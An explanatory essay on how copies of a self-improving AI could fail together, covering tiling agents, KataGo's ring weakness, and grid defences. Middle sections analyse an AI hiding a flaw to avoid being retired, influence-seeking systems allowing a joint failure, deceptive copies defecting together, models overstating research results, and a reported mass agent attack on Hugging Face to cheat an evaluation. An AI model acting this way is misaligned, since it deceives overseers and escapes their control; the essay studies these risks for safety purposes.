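Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a simplified version of this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. An agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same (LessWrong, *Tiling Agents*). The question is whether the later versions will keep the original's goals.

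In a simple version of their model, an agent acts only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. Before approving the successor, it has to prove this:

If the successor proves from T that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

Löb's theorem, a result from mathematical logic, prevents this, even though the agent already relies on T for its own actions. The theorem applies to any set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P.

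Let P be the false statement 0 = 1. If T could prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1, and would be useless. A consistent T therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true. In the same way, the agent can prove "if the successor proves this action safe, then it is safe" only if the agent can already prove the action safe itself. The agent would have to check every action in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor.

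The agent could instead give the successor weaker axioms, because T can prove that some weaker systems are reliable. But the successor would have to weaken the axioms again for its own successor, and after enough generations they would be too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this obstacle for some simplified agents. They left the problem open for agents that reason with probabilities and for those with limited computing power. They also stressed that a realistic AI would work very differently from their model.

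Some readers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice, because evolution produced people who can learn and change their minds without first solving a problem in logic. Defenders of the research replied that evolution never had to preserve a goal with extreme reliability through very many changes.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport build on this in *Understanding Trust* (2025), where an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would prefer not to modify that version when given the chance. They sketch proofs that certain agents that maximise expected value trust their later versions, provided that rewards depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. But they find these first results unsatisfying. In the simplest one, the agent chooses all its future behaviour in a single calculation,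 so it never has to trust a separate decision. Another depends on what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Even a complete solution might not reveal a flaw that the original system and its successor share. In Demski and colleagues' theorems, the agent judges later versions by its own beliefs. If the original and its successor both believe that every year has 365 days, the original has no reason to modify the successor. A method that reliably passes on goals and ways of reasoning could also reliably pass on a mistake like this.

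### A billion changes without a disaster

Yudkowsky wanted proofs because small risks add up. If each change has an independent chance ε of causing a disaster, the chance of surviving n changes is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For the weekly replacements considered earlier, n is 520 after ten years. Yudkowsky had in mind as many as a billion changes.

| Chance of disaster per change | Survives 520 changes | Survives 1 million | Survives 1 billion |
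|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 37% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99% |

Tests of average performance cannot show that a change has less than a one in 100 billion chance of causing a disaster. Proofs offer a different way to keep the total risk low. If the axioms are true and the checker works, every change with a valid proof has the proved property. If that property rules out disaster, the chance of survival is at least about 1 − δ, however many changes follow, where δ is the chance that the axioms or the checker are wrong.

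Proofs thus replace many independent risks with one shared risk. This helps over a long series of changes, because the system does not take a new risk each time, but it also means that copies running at the same time would all fail together. If an axiom is wrong, the error could affect every later version and all of its copies.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, agreed in an online discussion of the paper that the risks should not be independent, but thought that statistics might be enough to ensure this without logic. He proposed using martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Another researcher, Benja Fallenstein, explained how this could work. Let X measure the system's quality from 0 to 1, where 0 means a disaster from which it cannot recover. Suppose the system makes a change only if it does not lower the expected value of X. Because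 X is never more than 1, its expected value cannot exceed the chance that it is above 0. The chance of avoiding disaster forever is therefore at least as high as the starting value of X.

For example, a system that starts at X = 0.9 has at least a 90% chance of never having a disaster. The rule eventually forces the system to make safer changes. If every change had a 1% chance of disaster, X would have to rise by about 1% after each success to keep its expected value from falling. After ten changes, X would be too close to 1 to rise enough to justify an eleventh with the same risk. Another participant made a similar point, noting that if the chances of disaster are 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, the total stays below 2%.

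Fallenstein objected that this mostly restates the goal, because it does not explain how to find changes that satisfy the rule. Steinhardt thought the restatement was still useful because it suggests that a system should accept a risk only if it expects to learn something that will reduce later risks. Yudkowsky did not see where the statistical guarantees would come from. Ordinary tests assume that future situations resemble the tested ones, so their results may not hold when circumstances change. Someone replied that not all statistical tests need that assumption, but the discussion did not produce a method for measuring X.

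A shared flaw makes X especially hard to measure. A system that has not detected the flaw will overestimate its own quality, and may approve changes that the rule would forbid given the true value. Steinhardt's proposal therefore needs well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events to which the system assigns a 90% probability happen about 90% of the time.

### Is testing on copies enough?

Another online dispute was about whether an AI could avoid most of these problems by testing changes on copies of itself. One participant expected a general reasoning system to be cautious without any special theory. It would understand that a change might damage its ability to correct mistakes, so it would first try the change on a copy in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the copy could do no harm. This participant also thought that people would notice severe bugs quickly and that milder ones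 would only reduce performance. For example, OpenAI once accidentally penalised its game-playing bots for reaching level 25, and the bots still learned to play.

The other side pointed to Eurisko, an early program that could rewrite some of its own rules. It sometimes disabled itself, and its programmer had to notice and restart it. They also worried about pairs of errors that cancel out. A program that mistakenly minimises a score whose sign is also wrong does the right thing by accident, but if someone corrects only one of the errors, it pursues the opposite of its goal. The first participant replied that anyone would notice this immediately.

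OpenAI had a case close to this in 2019. While its researchers were training a language model from human feedback, a coding change reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would normally have made the model produce gibberish, but the change also reversed the sign of a second term, which kept the writing fluent. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. The result was obvious as soon as someone looked, which supports the optimistic view, but a similar error in a system running a power grid could cause harm before anyone looked.

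The two sides disagreed most about whether an AI would become able to change itself before it understood how to judge the changes. If so, it could accept a long series of changes that each seem worth the risk but together are likely to end badly.

Good test results may also be a poor guide to what later versions will be like. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, studied coding agents that edit their own code. Such systems usually continue from the version that scores best on a programming benchmark, but that score did not reliably indicate which version would lead to the best further improvements.

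Some flaws, such as the one that caused a backlog of requests from Waymo's cars at dark traffic signals, do not appear in a single copy. To find such a flaw in a sandbox, the system would have to simulate the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests.

### KataGo's hidden weakness

KataGo, a freely available program for the board game Go, improved by playing against itself. It became far stronger than any human but did not discover a serious weakness that its opponents could exploit.

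In Go, players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go AI. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. A simple extra rule stopped this. They then trained a second attacker, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

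The attacker was so bad at ordinary Go that it lost to amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its trick by studying its games, then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The researcher even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional almost certain to win.

Other Go programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but amateurs could beat this attacker, so a superhuman program should almost never lose to it. Human players also used the ring attack successfully against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai.

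KataGo's developer, David Wu, argued in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that all the programs had learned the same wrong way of judging whether a group of stones is safe. Another participant asked how anyone could know this without understanding how the networks work internally. Wang and colleagues had some direct evidence for KataGo. When they broke a ring by changing a single stone, the network's activity changed strongly in a few channels of one layer. Training KataGo against the attack changed the activity of those channels in a similar way.

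Wu suspected that the cause was the networks' convolutional design, which analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu suggested that the networks had learned a shortcut that worked in more than 99.9% of cases, so training did little to steer them towards the correct method.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training a Go program with a different design, a vision transformer, and found that it had the same weakness. They think the most likely remaining cause is self-play. A program that practises only against an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may never explore the positions that would expose their shared mistake. If so, self-play failed to expose KataGo's weakness for the same reason that a model might miss a flaw when it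 checks its own copies.

Attempts to repair KataGo have only partly worked. In December 2022 Wu set a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, to start from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but researchers trained new attackers that won with slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which KataGo and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other.

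The table gives the results of the ring attack against each version. "Positions searched" is roughly how many positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 positions, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players.

| Version attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| After training on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
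| After more such training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| After still more, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differed, so the rows do not measure steady progress or decline. More search generally helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 attacker won only 27% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. But searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and even then the original KataGo lost most of its games.

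In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. If this is typical, a self-improving system could repair a known flaw quickly, but finding one would take much more effort.

The newest network in these experiments dates from May 2024, and later reports are less systematic. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). Shin had a two-stone head start, KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, and Shin won the deciding game through careful, solid play. Nothing in that account suggests a ring attack. The best human player thus needed a two-stone head start to win by ordinary means, while the researcher using the ring attack could give KataGo nine stones and still win.

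In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could now beat even the strongest Go programs by deliberately playing in a chaotic, weak-looking way (三言财经, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). He said this works even when the program has a nine-stone head start. His claim about AlphaGo is hard to check because it retired from competition in 2017. His remarks suggest that the weakness may persist, but they are not a test of the newest version of KataGo.

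Unlike a self-improving general AI, KataGo cannot reason about itself or read about other programs' failures. A general AI could learn from KataGo's example and train attackers against its own copies. However, Go is an unusually easy place to look for flaws because its rules are complete and a program can simulate it perfectly, which is not true of a power grid.

The attacks were also deliberate. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness between KataGo's release in 2019 and their work, even though many players used the program. Ordinary use may therefore trigger such a flaw very rarely, which would make an accident less likely in any given year, but years of normal operation might not reveal the flaw.

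### Do models know when they are wrong?

Unlike KataGo, language models can answer questions about their own abilities. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at coding tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at making this distinction, except among Anthropic's Claude models. On longer tasks, several leading models became more overconfident as they worked. Only some models became more realistic after failing a few times.

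Part of the reason may be how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a model that is only 10% sure scores better on average by guessing. The paper suggests deducting points for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points, guessing raises the model's average score only when it is more than 90% sure. Such scoring could teach a model to admit doubt, but only about the kinds of question its developers thought to include.

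Models can also miss errors that they are able to recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same errors in a user's message or in the model's own answer. The 14 models tested failed to correct an average of 64.5% of the errors in their own answers, even though they could correct the same errors in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap. A second copy that reviews the work as if someone else had written it may therefore catch some errors that the first copy missed. It would be less likely to catch an error that the model fails to recognise no matter who wrote it, like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

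To improve itself, a system has to judge whether its own research has worked, which is a harder kind of self-assessment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but already knew of the human method. Epoch AI could detect the exaggeration because it had a known result for comparison. During a fast takeoff, developers would often have no such result and might have to rely on the system's own account of whether its successor was safe.

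## Whether a system that foresaw the failure would prevent it

A system that finds a flaw shared by its copies still needs a reason to act on it, and it may need permission. Its reasons depend on its aims, which might match those of its operators, extend only to keeping itself running, or include things its operators would oppose.

### When prevention costs money

A well-behaved system that shares its operators' aims could foresee the failure and still not prevent it. It could warn them clearly that all its copies might fail together, and recommend slower updates, spare capacity and a competitor's model for some of the controllers. These measures all cost money, and the operators may refuse. Developers generally want a model to accept such a decision, because a model that overrules people whenever it is confident would be dangerous when it is wrong. The system could therefore go on running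 the design it had warned about.

Refusing to give up a common AI system can make sense for each firm even when it is bad for all of them. Suppose ten firms can each save $30 million a year by using a common system instead of a separate one. The common system has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, and each firm that uses it adds $10 billion to the damage, or $100 million a year to the expected loss. All ten firms share that loss equally, whether or not they use the system, because a blackout stops everyone's business. Each firm that uses it therefore saves $30 million a year and bears only $10 million of the expected loss it adds.

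| Other firms using the common system | Yearly result for a firm that joins them | Yearly result for a firm that stays separate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$20 million | 0 |
| 5 | −$30 million | −$50 million |
| 9 | −$70 million | −$90 million |

A firm is $20 million better off using the common system, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each loses $70 million a year, whereas each would lose nothing if none used it.

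More generally, let s be what a firm saves by joining, L the expected loss that its joining adds, and n the number of parties who share that loss equally. The firm gains by joining if s > L/n, but the group gains only if s > L. In a real blackout the public would bear much of the loss, which makes n larger and joining more tempting. A single owner of all ten firms would bear the whole loss, and so would keep the systems separate.

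The damage might also grow faster than the number of users, because firms that are still working can help those that are not. If the expected loss is $10 million times the square of the number of users, the group gains $20 million with one or two users and nothing with three. The tenth firm still profits from adopting the system, because it saves $30 million and bears only $19 million of the $190 million in expected loss that it adds.

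An AI adviser that served each firm faithfully would therefore tell that firm to join. To prevent the failure, the adviser would have to give weight to the interests of people it doesn't work for. If copies of one model advised all ten firms, the copies could perhaps propose a joint agreement, though firms may not want a shared supplier to pass their plans to competitors.

Competition makes caution harder to keep up. A firm that pays for a separate system has a 90% chance of seeing no joint failure in ten years. During that time, rivals without one can charge less, and the firm may go out of business before it needs the separate system.

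Delay also makes prevention harder. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a world that has delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. Even if all of them meant well, people could not reverse this, partly because they would have no other way to get the work done.

Using several different models is not always safer than using one. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with a listener that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and each gets more human attention. Suppose careful checking gives one model a 0.5% yearly chance of failing everywhere, while dividing the same staff between two models, each running half the services, gives each a 2% chance. If the two fail independently, the yearly chance of losing every service falls from 0.5% to 0.04%, but the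 chance of losing half of them is about 4%. A system that shared its operators' aims might reasonably recommend either design, depending on how much worse a total failure would be.

### A system that wants only to keep running

An AI system that cared only about its own survival would still need electricity. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. People run the power plants and make the spare parts. The specialised chips that run AI models last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the world's most complicated supply chains. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, an AI cut off from the factories would lose about a sixth of its original computing power each year.

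This dependence would end with "self-sufficient AI", Ajeya Cotra's term in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* for AI systems that can use mines, factories and robots to maintain themselves and grow in number without any human work, mental or physical. Such systems could keep their power plants running even if a plague killed every human.

People disagree about how long a less independent AI could last. In one online debate, a participant argued that nuclear and hydroelectric plants can run for weeks or months without staff, and solar panels far longer. Another expected the grid to collapse within days and the AI to lose power within two weeks. A third imagined that everyone had died, leaving one AI as clever as a brilliant human, running on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. This participant argued that the AI could use scavenged parts to build more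 robots and run more copies of itself, without the grid. The second participant replied that the robots, chips and panels all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it.

The disagreement is partly about what has to survive. A large grid with nobody running it seems likely to last only days. Power stations that could run for months are little use once they disconnect, and Iberia's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. A single data centre with its own power supply could last much longer. One participant had expected the power to fail soon after people were gone, but came to accept that it might take months. The same participant thought independence would require at least a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people.

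Self-preservation gives the system a reason to prevent a long collapse, but this only partly protects the public. The system needs power only for its data centres, so it might secure that supply and do little for a hospital on another line. A short blackout might not threaten it at all. If its goal is to preserve its weights, those survive on a disk without power, and people would have strong reasons to switch the computers back on.

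A system that foresaw the failure might hide the flaw if it aims to keep running, because the obvious way to repair a defective model is to replace it. Suppose the flaw has a 1% chance of stopping the system for good this year, while reporting it carries a 50% chance that engineers retire the model. Not reporting the flaw would then be much safer for the system, though not for anyone who depends on it. Reporting it would be safer for the system if engineers normally repaired models without retiring them, and fixing it would be safer if the system could do so itself.

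Some people expected that an AI only slightly smarter than humans would not cause any catastrophe while it relied on them. Others answered that an AI could gain power without breaking anything. On this view, an AI that needs the power grid has a reason to keep it running, but not to obey people.

### When a joint failure would pay

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how systems with conflicting aims could come to allow or cause a joint failure. Training selects, from many ways of behaving, those that score well. A system that seeks influence for its own purposes will also score well, because people trust systems with more when they perform well. Christiano does not know how often training would produce such systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

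AI systems that seek influence would at first be useful and look harmless. A few might fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear. People would correct these failures and hand over more work. Eventually, society would reach the point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", meaning a breakdown of many automated systems together. A system that seeks influence would then have more to gain from its position after the catastrophe than from staying on good terms with its operators.

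Whether a system would gain influence by allowing a joint failure depends on how likely people are to recover. Suppose the system holds 20% of all influence while it behaves. After a joint failure, it would hold 90% if people could not regain control and none if they could. Preventing the failure then gives it more expected influence as long as the chance that people fail to recover is below 20/90, or about 22%. Each human crew that retires without a replacement raises that chance.

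Christiano expects the catastrophe to come at a time of strain, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock. Their failures worsen the disruption, which pushes other systems into conditions further from their training, and frightened people make mistakes as well. From outside, this might look much like an ordinary accident, but afterwards capable systems that seek influence are still running and people can probably no longer get rid of them.

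Such a system would therefore have reason to repair any accidental flaw that would stop its own copies, since a stopped copy has no influence. But it might not report a flaw in a rival's model, or one that would black out cities while leaving its own copies running.

*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, an essay by Cotra, applies similar reasoning to many copies of one model. As the copies transform technology, people understand less of what the copies do. Past some point, giving people roughly what they want is no longer the best way for the model to achieve most goals it might have.

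Christiano's account fits a fast takeoff less well because it assumes that AI is already in broad use, which Christiano thinks is less likely the faster progress is. With a fast enough takeoff, the same problem would arise inside a single laboratory. One reader who revisited the essay found it too vague to test because it doesn't specify whether the AIs must control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure becomes irrecoverable.

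### Whether powerful systems would police one another

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would watch one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them to heads of government. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup on the same day, but this is unlikely because the leaders have no strong way to coordinate or to hold one another to an agreement afterwards.

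Wei Dai, who also writes on AI risk, replied that a catastrophe might be a faster or surer route to influence than working within the rules. The systems might fear that people would otherwise take their influence back. They could seize property in the confusion, or frightened people might hand them more power in the hope of rescue. Dai also doubted that close coordination is necessary. In China's warlord era, many military commanders seized power at around the same time without coordinating closely. Dai suggested that most leaders today don't attempt coups because they would gain little they don't already have.

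Ngo answered that the outcome depends on whether the systems that would benefit can work together while others oppose them. This looks difficult if each has about as much power as a company does now, and fairly easy if each has as much as a country. Ngo thought AI would probably pass that threshold sooner or later if nobody learned to give it the right aims, but was quite uncertain. Dai raised the possibility that systems expecting to end up in control anyway would have no reason to risk a catastrophe, so they would prevent the joint failure and people would still lose control.

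Ngo's objection is strongest when the systems differ. A rival with other aims would lose from a catastrophe it did not choose, so it has a reason to prevent one. If one model runs the grid, the cars and the markets, the copies that would police the others have the same aims as the copies they are watching. Identical copies can still conflict if each wants influence for itself, as Rohin Shah pointed out, but they have little to fight over if they all want the same state of the world.

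### Whether people would get a warning

Hubinger expected advanced AI systems to be closely alike because copying and imitation are cheap. He concluded that if one system were deceptive, behaving well only until it could safely stop, the others would be too, and they would probably have similar goals. They could all wait for the best moment and then defect together, leaving people no chance to recover.

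A warning would normally come from a deceptive system that has to act too soon. It might have to because its developer could replace it with a model that has different goals, or because another deceptive system could act first. Neither risk is pressing if its successors and rivals share its goals.

Shah was not persuaded, and listed five ways in which a warning could still come.

| Possible warning | Hubinger's view of how similarity affects it |
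|---|---|
| A system too incompetent to count as aligned or misaligned does something bad, which shows that abler ones built the same way would deceive | Unsure, and would not call it a warning of deception |
| A misaligned but incompetent system tries to deceive people and they catch it | Less likely, because a coordinated defection is harder to bungle |
| A competent system that is about to be replaced gambles on a poor plan | Less likely, because its replacement would probably share its goals |
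| A person demonstrates convincingly that a system is misaligned | No real effect, but not a warning shot if it causes no harm |
| Another AI demonstrates it | Less likely, as Shah agreed |

Part of the dispute was over the definition of "warning shot." Hubinger required that a deployed model cause obvious harm in the real world. Shah also counted laboratory results, on the grounds that they can create agreement among experts.

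They also disagreed about the facts. Shah thought a complete absence of warnings would probably require a sudden jump in ability, from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a perfect joint plan. People constantly deceive one another without waiting until they can take over the world, and Shah saw no reason for AI to be different. Another participant offered mutiny as a counterexample. Sailors planning one keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may get no warning even though their strength and anger grew gradually.

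Shah estimated the chances of several kinds of incident, assuming no sudden jump and that nobody had solved the problem by the time AI could do each level of damage. The estimate was 95% for incidents that mostly damage trust, such as an assistant lying about what it can do, 90% for something comparable to a crime, such as embezzlement, 60% for major damage, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. So even Shah, the more optimistic of the two, did not expect a warning on the scale of the disaster itself.

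Good safety work could remove some of the warnings before a large failure. Christiano suggests that people who deal promptly with small failures may see no medium-sized ones, and that they may be unwilling to pay for expensive protection without a clear warning.

### An attack by hundreds of agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, METR, August 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without authorisation during an evaluation in July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face.

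The Hugging Face incident is strong evidence that large numbers of agents can act together against their operator's wishes without anyone arranging it as an experiment. Most of the activity came from a single model. The incident also weakens the hope that AIs would police one another. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explanatory website, METR found no evidence that any of the 1,200 agents tried to warn a human, though at least three considered it. The agents' behavior also doesn't fit a theory in which each AI looks after only itself. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, reports that agents often helped their peers even when this set back their own tasks, and that some ended their own runs early for the group's benefit.

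The agents' aims were narrower than those in Christiano's account. Most joined the attack to learn how the evaluation would score them, so that they could cheat, and there is no sign that they wanted lasting influence. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Before METR published its findings, the security expert Alan Woodward said in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026) that the AI had not gone rogue but had cheated at a task it was given. His point about cheating has held up better than "asked to do something, and it did it", which is hard to accept as a full description because later evidence shows that the agents knew the attack was outside their assignments.

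The 700 were also a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation, many of which had no contact with the others. Their number is therefore a poor guide to what share of a model's copies would join such an attack elsewhere. The agents did not run a power grid, and their behaviour does not show whether they would have prevented one from failing by accident.

The incident supports Shah's view of warnings more than Hubinger's. Agents built largely on one model misbehaved together, and people could study the incident afterwards, but they did not catch it early. The attack lasted more than a day and wound down only after many of the agents' runs had ended. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself described it as a warning. But Hubinger's prediction was about systems that understand when they are strong enough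 to win and wait until then. These agents did not wait, so their behavior is not evidence of what more patient systems would do. Cotra expects capabilities to advance extremely fast over the following six months, and is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late.

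## Defences and what they cost

Operators can limit the damage when an AI system's copies fail at once, and most of the methods for doing so are older than AI. They can't count on the system to prevent such a failure, or on a smaller failure happening first as a warning.

The defences are easier to compare on an imaginary grid with illustrative figures. It has 100 control areas that each supply 3 GW, for a total of 300 GW. A separate copy of the same AI model runs each area, and each year there is a 1% chance that a flaw stops all the copies at once. An area counts as lost when nothing is controlling it.

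### Releasing new versions gradually

In a staged rollout, the operator tries a new version in a few areas and widens its use only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the version runs in one of 100 areas in the first week, five in the second and 25 in the third, and then in all of them. An update that crashes almost immediately, as CrowdStrike's did, would stop one area instead of 100.

A staged rollout works less well against a flaw with a rare trigger. If the trigger occurs separately in each area about once a year, the chance that it occurs during the rollout's 31 area-weeks is 45% (1 − e^(−31/52)). If one event reaches every area together about once a year, the chance depends only on the rollout's length of three weeks, and is about 6%. The rollout would have to last 2.3 years for a 90% chance that such an event occurs during it.

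The main drawback of a staged rollout is delay. If an update closes a security hole, attackers can study the update to find the hole, then attack the areas that are still waiting. If a new version arrived every week, as it might in a fast takeoff, the grid would always be running four versions: the newest in one area, the next in five, the next in 25 and the oldest in 69. Running several versions may not prevent a simultaneous failure, because all four could have inherited the same flaw. The staged rollout also has to cover data files and settings, because the file that caused Cloudflare's outage went to every machine at once.

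### One model or four

The operator could instead divide the areas among four models from different developers, with 25 areas each. Let s be the yearly chance that a flaw common to all four models stops them together, and u the chance that a particular model stops because of a flaw of its own. The chance of losing everything is

s + (1 − s)u⁴

and the chance of losing at least a quarter of the areas is

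1 − (1 − s)(1 − u)⁴

In the table, each model still has about a 1% chance of failing in a year.

| Arrangement | Yearly chance of losing all 100 areas | Yearly chance of losing at least 25 |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 1% |
| Four models, independent failures | 1 in 100 million | 3.9% |
| Four models, a tenth of failures shared | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| Four models, half of failures shared | 0.5% | 2.5% |

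The formulas count models that fail in the same year, so they overstate the chance of losing everything at the same moment. Even so, using four models that share a tenth of their failures, instead of one model, makes a total loss a tenth as likely, but it makes the operator more than three times as likely to lose at least a quarter of the grid.

Every row has the same average loss, about one area a year. Variety therefore reduces the expected damage only if losing the whole grid is more than about four times as bad as losing a quarter of it. It probably is, because working areas can help restart the others.

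But if one model fails, the areas run by the others might also lose power. ENTSO-E put the largest sudden imbalance that mainland Europe's grid could survive at about 20%. If failing copies shut down the power stations in their areas, losing 25 areas could bring down the other 75. The yearly chance of a total blackout would then rise from 1% with one model to almost 4% with four independent models. Ten models with ten areas each might be safer, because load shedding could cover a 10% loss, though at least one of the ten would fail about every ten years. If the failing copies only stopped sending instructions and the power stations held their last settings, four models might be enough.

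Each extra model needs its own tests, maintenance and trained staff. Each model also runs in fewer areas, so there is less operating experience with it. Different models can also interfere with each other. For example, two models in neighbouring areas might both correct the same surplus and turn it into a shortage. There may also not be ten models on the market whose failures are close to independent.

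### A fallback with as little in common as possible

A simple fallback controller can protect better than using several AI models. Suppose each of the 100 areas has a fallback that follows fixed rules, and that a design flaw makes all 100 fail one time in 20 when the operator needs them. If every area uses the same AI model, the fallbacks cut the chance of losing all the areas from 1% a year to 0.05%, compared with 0.1% for four models that share a tenth of their failures. With the fallbacks, the chance of losing at least a quarter of the areas is also 0.05%.

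This assumes that whatever stops the AI model does not also make the fallback more likely to fail. If the same cause stopped the fallback half the time, the yearly chance of losing everything would be 0.5%. Using different software for the fallback does not by itself prevent such shared failures. A fallback that draws power from the same supply will stop when that supply fails. One that receives its readings over the same network will stop, or act on the same false readings, when the network goes wrong. Frequency is useful because a local device can measure it without a network.

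The fallback also needs its own specification. Ron and colleagues traced some of the failures in their AI-written programs to an ambiguous rule about angles, which let programmers measure either the angle between two lines or 360 degrees minus that angle. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, but they gave different answers in borderline cases because of how the programs had to compare rounded numbers. A fallback written from the same specification as the main system could contain the same mistake, especially if the AI model that runs the grid also wrote the fallback.

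A fallback is safer if it has a smaller job, such as keeping the frequency within bounds without trying to minimise costs. But even a simple rule can be a shared flaw, as Germany's 50.2 Hz setting was.

The fallback also needs a rule for when it takes over. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define safe limits for their equipment and to return to non-AI control when the AI's output falls below set standards. They also suggest checking that output against other evidence, such as readings from separate temperature or vibration sensors. This check could catch a controller that is still running but sending bad commands.

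A fallback costs money to maintain and test, and the grid will probably run less efficiently while the fallback is controlling it. It can also take over when nothing is wrong. If each of the 100 fallbacks did this once a year, the operator would have about two false takeovers a week, and might loosen the limits until the fallback no longer acted in time.

### How an airliner does it

The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, combines several of these defences. Its pilots control pitch and roll through five computers, two of one type and three of another. The two types come from different manufacturers and use different processors. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that checks them, with separately written software. If the channels disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over.

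As more equipment fails, the control rules become simpler, until the pilot's stick sets the position of the control surfaces directly. If all the computers stop, the pilots can still keep the aircraft under control through mechanical links to the rudder and the adjustable tailplane while they try to restore the computers. These links need hydraulic pressure, so the aircraft has three separate hydraulic systems. If the main electrical supply fails, a small turbine drops into the airflow to provide emergency power.

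Running flight controls on different types of computer protects well against a flaw in one type but less well against a fault in the sensors they all rely on. In June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 with controls of this kind. The autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a simpler mode, as designed. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew had put the aircraft into a stall and did not recognise it. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. Different software could not make up for sensors that all iced over, and the last fallback was a crew with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

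### Limits and automatic halts

An operator can also limit what each copy may do, but the limit has to account for all the copies making the same mistake. If a copy may change its area's output by 10% at once, one bad copy moves 0.3 GW, which would barely affect the grid. But 100 copies making the same change would move 30 GW, ten times what mainland Europe's reserves cover. With a limit of 1% a minute, the 100 copies would need a full minute to move 3 GW, the amount the reserves can cover, which would give the fallback time to act.

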